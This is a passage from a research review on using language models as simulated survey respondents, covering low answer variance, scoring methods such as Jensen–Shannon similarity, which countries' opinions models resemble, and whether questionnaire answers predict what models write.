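On the question about government responsibility, the averages were close (5.56 for people and 5.42 for GPT-3.5), so comparing only the averages would have suggested that GPT-3.5 simulated people well. But many people chose the ends of the scale on the income questions, while GPT-3.5's answers formed a bell curve. On the gender questions, nearly all its answers fell in the category people chose most often.

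According to Zhou and colleagues, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found the same problem when they gave ChatGPT ten traits of each respondent in the American National Election Studies and asked about feelings toward 11 social and political groups. ChatGPT's answers looked remarkably similar to the respondents' overall but varied considerably less. The number of respondents needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so someone who plans a real survey from simulated answers with half the real standard deviation would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

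Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, in *AI as Respondent*, had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, rate descriptions of families from experiments with 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. The models mostly got the direction and order of the effects right, for example by rating families with better communication higher. But the variance of their ratings ranged from 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and the differences between groups of respondents were too small.

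Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, found that models had a strong bias and little variance on each topic, but that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They therefore reject the explanation that answers vary little because a model resembles one narrow section of society, such as liberal graduates. A model's answers may resemble those of pensioners on one question and students on another.

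The answers vary too little to fit the idea of a divided population, and they also fit poorly with the idea of one respondent with a recognizable outlook. Researchers therefore cannot correct them by giving less weight to one overrepresented group. Some of the randomness in the answers could come from the question format, since a preference for a letter or position favors different opinions on different questions.

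Some methods do produce a realistic spread of answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one that Maier and colleagues tested on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. A model writes its reaction in free text, and software measures how similar the text is to a reference statement for each rating. The method's ranking of people's intentions to buy the products was about 90% as reliable as people are when they repeat their own answers. But the software spreads each reply over several ratings, so a realistic spread does not prove that the model's replies vary as much as people's.

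A wide spread of answers doesn't prove that a model is simulating a population either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some models split almost evenly on every question after averaging over the order of the options, which looks more like random answering.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of simulating people with a newer model, GPT 5.4, one much faster than the other. The fast method was at least as good as the slow one, but both sets of answers still differed meaningfully from those of real people.

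### When the model is better at forecasting

Some tuned models behave as one would expect of a forecaster. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model correctly stated a 70/30 split when it described the distribution in a single reply, but gave the same answer in all 200 runs when it had to pick one outcome at a time. Step-by-step reasoning did not solve this problem.

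Hu and colleagues tested how accurate such estimates are. They combined 20 datasets on subjects including political attitudes, moral dilemmas and risky choices, and tested 45 models. The prompt described a group of people, and the score compared the model's distribution with the group's:

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)]

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, U is an even split over the options, and TVD is the total variation distance. If people split 70/30 and the model predicts 60/40, the score is 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 50. A model that puts all its probability on the more common answer scores −50. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance between P and U across the whole dataset, because that distance is zero for a question on which people are evenly divided.

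Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.80, so it closed about 40% of the gap between an even split and the human answers. Ten models scored below zero. Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. This fits the idea that a good simulator is a well-informed forecaster, although eight is a small sample.

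Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the advantage shrank as people became more divided (a correlation of −0.942). The two kinds of model scored about the same at a normalised entropy of 0.8, which is a 76/24 split on a yes/no question. Base models did better on more divided questions, such as one with a 60/40 split (an entropy of 0.97).

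Hu and colleagues attribute this to the aims of training. A base model learns to give some probability to everything people write, while tuning rewards a model for concentrating on the best response. They estimate that tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making the answers less spread out.

However, the researchers used first-token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, because stated percentages were consistently more accurate for tuned models. If they had used token probabilities for both, tuning would probably have looked worse. The results show that the trade-off exists even when tuned models are used as forecasters, but they don't measure how well the same models would do as a sample of respondents.

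### Coherent choices as evidence of one respondent

Mazeika and colleagues make the most detailed case for treating a model as one respondent. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B".

One test was whether a model's choices contradicted each other. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no consistent ranking. Among three outcomes, two of the eight possible patterns of choices are such cycles, so random choices would produce them 25% of the time. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%, so their choices were clearly not random.

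The researchers also gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. They assumed that this number varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1 and the averages differ by 0.36, the model chooses x 60% of the time. The variation could come from one respondent who wavers, but the same formula would fit a population of people who never waver and simply disagree with one another. A good fit therefore does not show that there is only one respondent.

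We would also expect few cycles in the choices of a model that plays the same character every time, or of one that ranks outcomes by its forecast of how much most people would like them. Mazeika and colleagues show that the choices are orderly, but any of these explanations could account for the order.

Critics have questioned whether the order exists outside the forced choices. Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences far less often, and in Hung's comparison, forced choices poorly predicted behavior in the point-collecting tasks. Mazeika and colleagues' format also did not allow refusals or hedged answers.

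They also found that larger models had more decisive preferences. Averaging over both orders of the options makes a model that nearly always chooses A look indifferent, so some of this difference may come from larger models having weaker letter preferences.

### Why the reading can differ between models

The population and many-character readings fit a base model best. It continues text, and a poll question with nothing before it could come from almost any kind of writer. Its answer is then an average over the people who might have written the next line, as in Argyle and colleagues' formula, with weights that depend on the training text and the prompt.

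An instruction-tuned model without a persona normally answers as the assistant its developers trained it to be. Its answers can be nearly unanimous even where people disagree, as with text-davinci-003, which put almost all its probability on one option. It therefore makes more sense to read such a model as one respondent or one character than as many simulated ones. If the researcher instead asks the same model for percentages, its answer is a forecast of how people would respond, so the prompt can change how the answer should be interpreted as well as the answer itself.

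With a persona prompt, much of the variety comes from the list of personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But if the model always gives the most likely answer for each persona, the sample can look right overall and be wrong about every group. Take two groups of equal size (the figures are invented):

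| | Real share of "yes" | Share if everyone gives the group's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 100% |
| Group B | 40% | 0% |
| Both groups | 55% | 50% |

The overall result is only five points off, but the simulation has widened the gap between the groups from 30 points to 100. A researcher who checked only the total would conclude that the simulation had worked.

Hu and colleagues found that models scored 1.27 to 4.61 points lower, depending on the model, when they simulated a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.91 points) and smallest for men and women (1.24). The researchers deliberately picked questions on which the groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on most questions.

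### Testing simulated participants against real ones

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers justify replacing people with models. Many researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it on related questions for which they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it is suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

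Cui and colleagues tested language models on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant result from it would be no evidence that the effect exists in people.

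Simulations of particular individuals can look more successful. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people at length and used the interviews to build a simulation of each. Hullman and colleagues report that the simulations reproduced people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure is relative to people's own consistency, so if they repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68%.

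Even a small average error can mislead if it affects some groups more than others. Suppose 50% of men and 47% of women support a policy, and the simulation gives 50% and 51%. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the overall error is only two points, but the simulation wrongly shows women as more supportive than men.

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for studies that need reliable estimates. The researcher surveys some real people, simulates the same people, and uses the difference to correct a larger simulated sample. In its simplest form, the calculation is

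corrected average = average of the large simulated sample + average of (real − simulated) for the people surveyed

Suppose 70% of the large simulated sample says yes. Among the people surveyed, 60% say yes, but 68% do when the model simulates their answers. The corrected figure is then 70 + (60 − 68) = 62%. The people surveyed have to be comparable to those in the larger sample, or the correction will be wrong.

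In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Hullman writes that existing studies increased their effective sample size by at most about 15%, even with far more simulated answers than human ones. With a 15% gain, a survey of 1,000 people would be as precise as one of 1,150.

All these tests compare a model's answers with human answers. They can show whether the model predicts human answers well or is a good substitute for a population, but not whether a 60/40 answer reflects the model's own uncertainty.

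### Choosing a scoring method for each reading

When a researcher treats the model as a forecaster of human answers, the natural method is to ask it for percentages and compare them with human data. A researcher who also wants to know which opinions go together has to ask for that directly, for example by requesting the share of people who would say yes to both of two questions.

To treat a model as a population, a researcher needs sets of answers that each come from one simulated respondent. The shares for single questions don't show how answers are related, even if they match the human figures exactly. She can sample whole questionnaires, each in its own conversation, and compare the spread of answers and the correlations between them with those in a real survey. With a base model, she can also use the token probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones, provided that most of the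 probability is on the answer options.

A researcher studying the characters a model can play needs written answers under many persona prompts, and some with no persona prompt. She wants to measure how far the answers move from one prompt to the next, and averaging over the prompts would remove that variation.

A researcher who wants to treat the model as one respondent should collect written answers in separate conversations, vary the wording and format of the questions, and count refusals. Token probabilities can replace written answers only where the two match. Greedy decoding would hide the uncertainty the researcher wants to measure.

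## What the scores say about whose values a model shares

The best-known finding from these surveys is that language models answer more like people in some countries than in others. This finding depends on how researchers score answers, treat refusals and format questions, even though the comparison with thousands of real respondents makes it look convincing. Even a sound ranking of countries would describe only questionnaire answers, so researchers have also begun to test whether those answers match the advice, letters and other text that models write for users.

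### The GlobalOpinionQA comparison

Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 of their 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the other 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained on human preferences and with Constitutional AI, the company's method of training a model on a written list of principles. Most of the training text was in English, and North Americans supplied most of the preferences.

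The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, saying roughly that if it had to select one option, its answer would be the one that followed. This made a refusal unlikely. They then read the probabilities of the options.

For each question, they measured how similar the model's opinion distribution was to a country's, using one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, and averaged the results:

similarity(P, Q) = 1 − √[½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i))]

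P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's, M is the average of the two, and the sums run over the options i. Each sum measures how far one of the distributions lies from their average. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no option in common.

When the model received the questions as written, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The main conclusions stayed largely the same when the answer options were shuffled.

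One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If all the other answers were for democracy, the model's similarity is 0.55 with Americans and 0.22 with Russians. The model is closer to Americans, but it shows almost none of the disagreement among them. A coin toss between the two options would score higher with both groups, at 0.92 with Americans and 0.70 with Russians, and would also be closer to Americans.

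In a second condition, the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, using six countries. Its answers became most similar to those of the named country, including when that country was China or Russia. On individual questions, the match could still be poor. When the model answered as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "Morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. It gave "Morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. The model chose "Mostly disagree" when asked how a Turk would respond to the claim that most people are better off in a free market, but most Turks agree with the claim.

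The third condition used questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model's answers in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. The model had translated the questions itself. But native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5 on average, so bad translation is an unlikely explanation.

Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys were not designed for language models, which limits the construct validity of the scores, and that flaws in the measurement may have introduced bias. They also point out that a national average hides differences of opinion within a country.

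### How a model without views can resemble a country

The coin toss shows a general problem, which is easier to see on a scale with three points. Suppose people in country X split 60/30/10 over the three options and people in country Y split 20/30/50. One model answers at random, another always picks the first option, and a third always picks the middle one.

| Model | Alignment with X | Alignment with Y | Jensen–Shannon similarity with X | Jensen–Shannon similarity with Y |
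|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Always picks the first option | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Always picks the middle option | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The alignment scores use Santurkar and colleagues' formula, which counts the steps along the scale. The random model holds no view, and it appears closer to Y than to X on both measures only because Y's answers are more evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in real models.

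The first two models have the same alignment with X, although one always gives X's most common answer and the other gives answers that don't depend on the question. A score of 0.75 with X is therefore hard to interpret alone, so it helps to also report what a random model and a middle-option model would score with the same country. A real model that scored 0.80 with X and 0.85 with Y would beat the random model by 0.05 in X but only match it in Y, even though its raw score is higher in Y.

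### Stated percentages in 66 countries

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* repeats the comparison using verbalised distributions. The researchers, who also wrote *Speak vs. Know*, selected 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey and had models write out a percentage for each option. They refer to seven models but list and report results for eight, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They compared the models with 66 countries and regions, and tested translated prompts for ten of the countries.

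DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored highest with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), followed by Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. It scored lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788), and China was also among the bottom six. A developer's nationality is evidently a poor guide to whose answers its model's percentages resemble.

As a baseline, the researchers averaged the human distributions of all the countries and measured how close this average was to each country's own. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. It matched most countries worse than the average did, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, which ranked high on raw scores. Opinions in these three countries are close to the international average, so many sets of answers would match them well. Their high scores therefore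 do not indicate any particular affinity with the model.

The researchers also shuffled the options and changed the worked examples in the prompt. The scores across countries hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.966 between old and new. This test is less demanding than it appears, because both sets of scores use the same human data. Even a model that answered every question at random would have a correlation of 1, since its scores would depend only on how evenly each country's respondents are divided.

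Translated prompts did better here than in GlobalOpinionQA. Combined with three ways of prompting, translation improved the match with the country in more than 82% of 240 cases. The average score with China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and the average score with Germany rose from 0.841 in English to 0.861 in German.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Durmus and colleagues emphasise which country a model resembles most, whereas the later study measures whether the score with one country rises. A score can rise without changing the ranking of countries. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.850 with China, still below its 0.897 with the United States in English. The studies also used different models and scoring methods, and either difference could explain the rest of the conflict.

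A higher score with China does not prove that the answers became more like those of people in China, either. If translation makes a model's percentages more even, its scores may rise with many countries at once. Researchers can check this by also scoring the Chinese-language answers against countries where people speak other languages.

### Country and social position in Europe

A model may match one country's answers better than another's because of the kinds of people who live there. If a model resembles educated people and Sweden has more of them than Bulgaria, it will seem to resemble Swedes. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tried to separate the effect of country from that of traits such as education, using the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel.

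They put 47 questions in English to ten current models or settings from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words, and the researchers kept the most common answer, so they treated each model as a single respondent. They then compared it with each person separately:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / length of the scale

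They averaged this over each person's questions, then over the people in a group. The average was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with Scandinavian and central European countries generally near the top and some Balkan and Baltic ones near the bottom. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, or a little under one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

The models also agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes and professional jobs. The largest gap within any one social trait was 0.051, between Protestants and the two least matched religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People living comfortably on their household income scored up to 0.039 higher than those who were struggling, while women scored only about 0.01 higher than men.

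To test whether these differences explain the national ones, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of social traits. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029, and for DeepSeek V4 it did not change to three decimal places. Some social differences remained after the reweighting, especially in religion, but the result makes it unlikely that education or income fully explains the national pattern.

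Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in how much individuals agreed with a model. When 15 social traits were added, the highest figure was 42.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7. More than half of the variation therefore remained unexplained for every model, so "the model shares Swedish values" is a poor description of how much it agrees with any one Swede.

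The choice of questions also affects the result. The survey includes 21 items from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, each of which describes a fictional person, such as one who wants to be rich, and asks how much the respondent is like them. On these items alone, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium. The other questions cover topics like European unification, climate change and gay rights, which national politics probably influences more.

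Refusals also narrowed the set of questions used in the national comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mistral Large. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, so that every model faced the same set. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions. One asked respondents to place themselves between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

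This measure rewards middle answers. If people spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 scores 0.73 on average for agreement with them, while one that always answers 0 scores 0.50. Wightman and colleagues found a tendency towards the middle in Mistral Large and Claude Opus (version 4.7 in their main text, 4.6 in the appendix). These models also had the highest overall scores, between 0.703 and 0.745, so a high score may partly reflect cautious answers. They calculated how a model that always chose the midpoint would score with each social group, and concluded that a tendency towards the middle could not explain the main differences between groups, though it may contribute to some.

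### National findings that recur

| | Durmus and colleagues | *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* | Wightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the answer | Option probabilities | Stated percentages | Most common of 20 written answers |
| Closest countries | United States, Canada, Australia, parts of Europe and South America | United States, Chile, Slovakia, Mongolia (DeepSeek-R1) | Sweden, other Scandinavian and central European countries |
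| Naming a country in the prompt | Closer to that country | Usually closer | Not tested |
| Translating the prompt | No closer | Usually closer | Not tested |

All three scoring methods place models close to rich Western countries, and this holds for models released years apart. The European study adds some independent support because it uses a different survey and compares models with individuals, whose agreement with a single answer does not depend on how divided their country is. Its survey did not include the United States, so it cannot confirm the result there.

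The finer rankings are much less secure. Mongolia ranks high when a model states percentages, but both the human baseline in this study and the correction in *Speak vs. Know* weaken that result. The effect of translation differs between studies. Gap sizes depend on the measure, so the 0.11 gap between the United States and Egypt on one scale cannot be compared directly with the 0.09 gap between Sweden and Bulgaria on another.

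All three studies are also limited by their use of questions with fixed answers. Their agreement is good evidence that models' questionnaire answers lean towards Western opinion, but it doesn't show whether models lean the same way when someone asks for advice about a marriage or a job.

### Whether survey answers predict what models write

Questionnaires about values predict some behaviour in people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether this holds for 17 models. They gave each model established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then a related task of the kind users request.

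- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. The researchers counted words linked to gender stereotypes.
- For racism, white and Black users who were otherwise identical asked where to live in an American city. The researchers measured whether the models sent white users to better-off neighbourhoods.
- For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

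The tests did fairly well by some of the usual standards. Rewording an item or changing its punctuation made little difference, although reversing the answer options made the results much less reliable. Scores on different tests were also related in the expected ways. But none of the tests predicted behaviour in the matching task. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, from weak to strong, so models that rejected sexist or racist statements more firmly tended to show more of the corresponding bias in their letters or recommendations.

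With 17 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The tasks may also measure something different from the tests. A model can reject the statement that women seek power over men and still describe a female student as warm and a male one as brilliant, because the two responses draw on different things it has learned. This would explain the lack of a positive correlation, but not the negative ones. The reason the tests fail to predict behavior on the tasks matters little to a researcher who wants to know what users will receive.

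In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the same values in different ways. They gave eight open models a long and a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and two personality questionnaires. For comparison, they used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, so the replies could be linked to the values of the people who identified with them.

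The researchers measured the probability each model gave each full reply. For each value, they averaged the log probabilities of the replies linked to it, then ranked the ten values from most to least favoured. They did the same for five personality traits.

| Average rank correlation over eight models | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
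| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. The results varied widely between models. For values, the correlation between the replies and the long questionnaire was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. Rankings of ten items are noisy and rankings of five are noisier, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single models.

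Adding up log probabilities favours short replies, as it does when researchers score the words of an option. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages per token, and the gap remained significant. They also checked that the prepared replies were plausible for the models by ranking the five prepared replies to a query together with ten that the model had written. The most probable prepared reply had a median rank of fourth out of 15.

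The low correlations may still exaggerate the disagreement, because noise normally limits the correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.74 and the reply measure only 0.40 (the second figure is invented), the correlation would be about √(0.74 × 0.40) = 0.54 even if both measured exactly the same values. Song and colleagues found that replies linked to the same value received inconsistent scores, which could mean that the models have no stable value of that kind or that the reply measure is noisy.

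The researchers tested whether the two measures are related in people. Participants who scored high on a value in the questionnaire tended to identify more with the replies linked to it, even when the researchers had established those links with other participants. The lack of a clear relationship in the models is therefore not simply due to comparing unrelated things, although the test does not show how strong the relationship in models should be.

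Song and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires make their purpose too obvious. An item about helping others reveals which value is being tested, so a model can give the socially desirable answer each time. Real queries contain far fewer such clues. When the researchers rewrote items to hide the purpose, models answered items about the same value less consistently.

Persona prompts followed the same pattern. Describing a person's demographic traits shifted the questionnaire answers in the directions seen among people, but it did not shift the probabilities of the replies that way. Song and colleagues did not test the country prompts of GlobalOpinionQA. If the result carries over to them, a country prompt may make a model answer a poll like a Russian without much changing the advice it gives.

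A remaining objection is that a general questionnaire measures values in the abstract, while advice depends on the situation. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by testing both in the same scenario. A model first states whether each of ten values should be encouraged, discouraged or neither when advising the user. It then writes the advice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. A mismatch therefore cannot come from comparing different situations. The paper summarizes its finding in its subtitle, "When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions".

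Models' descriptions of their own behaviour are not a much better guide. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they would do with what they did in tests. In matching a model's behaviour, its answers about itself scored 0.24, its answers about capable AI agents in general 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves 0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Models from the leading laboratories were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying how they themselves differ from other models.

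These figures concern predictions about behaviour, not opinions, so they do not transfer to polls. But they do suggest that a model's self-description can be partly right without self-knowledge. If most assistants behave alike, a general idea of how assistants behave will predict any one of them fairly well. A poll answer that describes the model as fair-minded may be accurate for the same reason, in which case its accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge.

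*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, also questions whether a term such as "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person, and suggests that self-report tests may be unsuitable for models. The evidence on behaviour so far supports that concern, though it mainly covers personal values, personality and prejudice. None of these studies tests whether a model whose poll answers resemble those of Swedes also gives advice that Swedes would agree with.

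### Comparing models and detecting change

A biased measurement can still be useful for comparisons. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier and whether someone has lost weight. Similarly, a poll might measure every model's opinions inaccurately and still rank the models correctly.

Survey scores can rank models correctly if the error is about the same for every model. Suppose two models would agree with a policy in 40% and 50% of ordinary conversations (the figures are invented). If the questionnaire adds ten points to both, the results are 50% and 60%, and the order is correct. If it adds 25 points to the first model and five to the second, the results are 65% and 55%, and the order is reversed. Letter preferences, refusal rates and the tendency towards middle answers all differ between models, so researchers cannot assume that the error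 is equal.

Some evidence supports the defence. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers, the overall scores were unstable. DeepSeek V4's 95% interval, for example, ran from 0.594 to 0.650. The differences between social groups stayed much the same, and the researchers conclude that these differences mean more than the overall scores. But the study, like GYROval, used only one question format, so it does not counter Hung's finding that differences between models depend mostly on the instrument.

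The results of Jung and colleagues are a more serious problem because they concern how the test ranks models. A company that used the sexism test to choose between models would tend to pick one whose reference letters were more biased. A negative correlation would still be informative if it were stable, but nobody would know to reverse the ranking without first measuring bias in the letters.

Detecting change within one model seems easier, since many of its quirks stay the same. Durmus and colleagues propose using their framework to measure what happens when developers add training text in more languages or collect feedback from more varied people. But training can also alter how a model answers questionnaires. Suppose a model's answers first split 60/30/10, like those of country X above, and after further training it always picks the first option. Its alignment with X falls from 1.00 to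 0.75 and with Y from 0.60 to 0.35. It appears to have moved away from both countries, although its most likely answer hasn't changed. A researcher who also reported how concentrated the answers were would notice this.

A finding of no change is also hard to interpret. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of training on human preferences had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The training may not have changed the model's opinions, or the measure may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change.

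*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) sets out a test of whether training that changes a model's survey answers also changes its behaviour. The researchers wrote 594 descriptions of how a person might express ten basic values, and used them to train models towards chosen values through survey answers. They then test each model on survey questions it has not seen and on separate benchmarks of behaviour. If only the survey answers change, the training has taught the model to answer questionnaires differently, and a higher survey score would not be evidence that users receive different replies.
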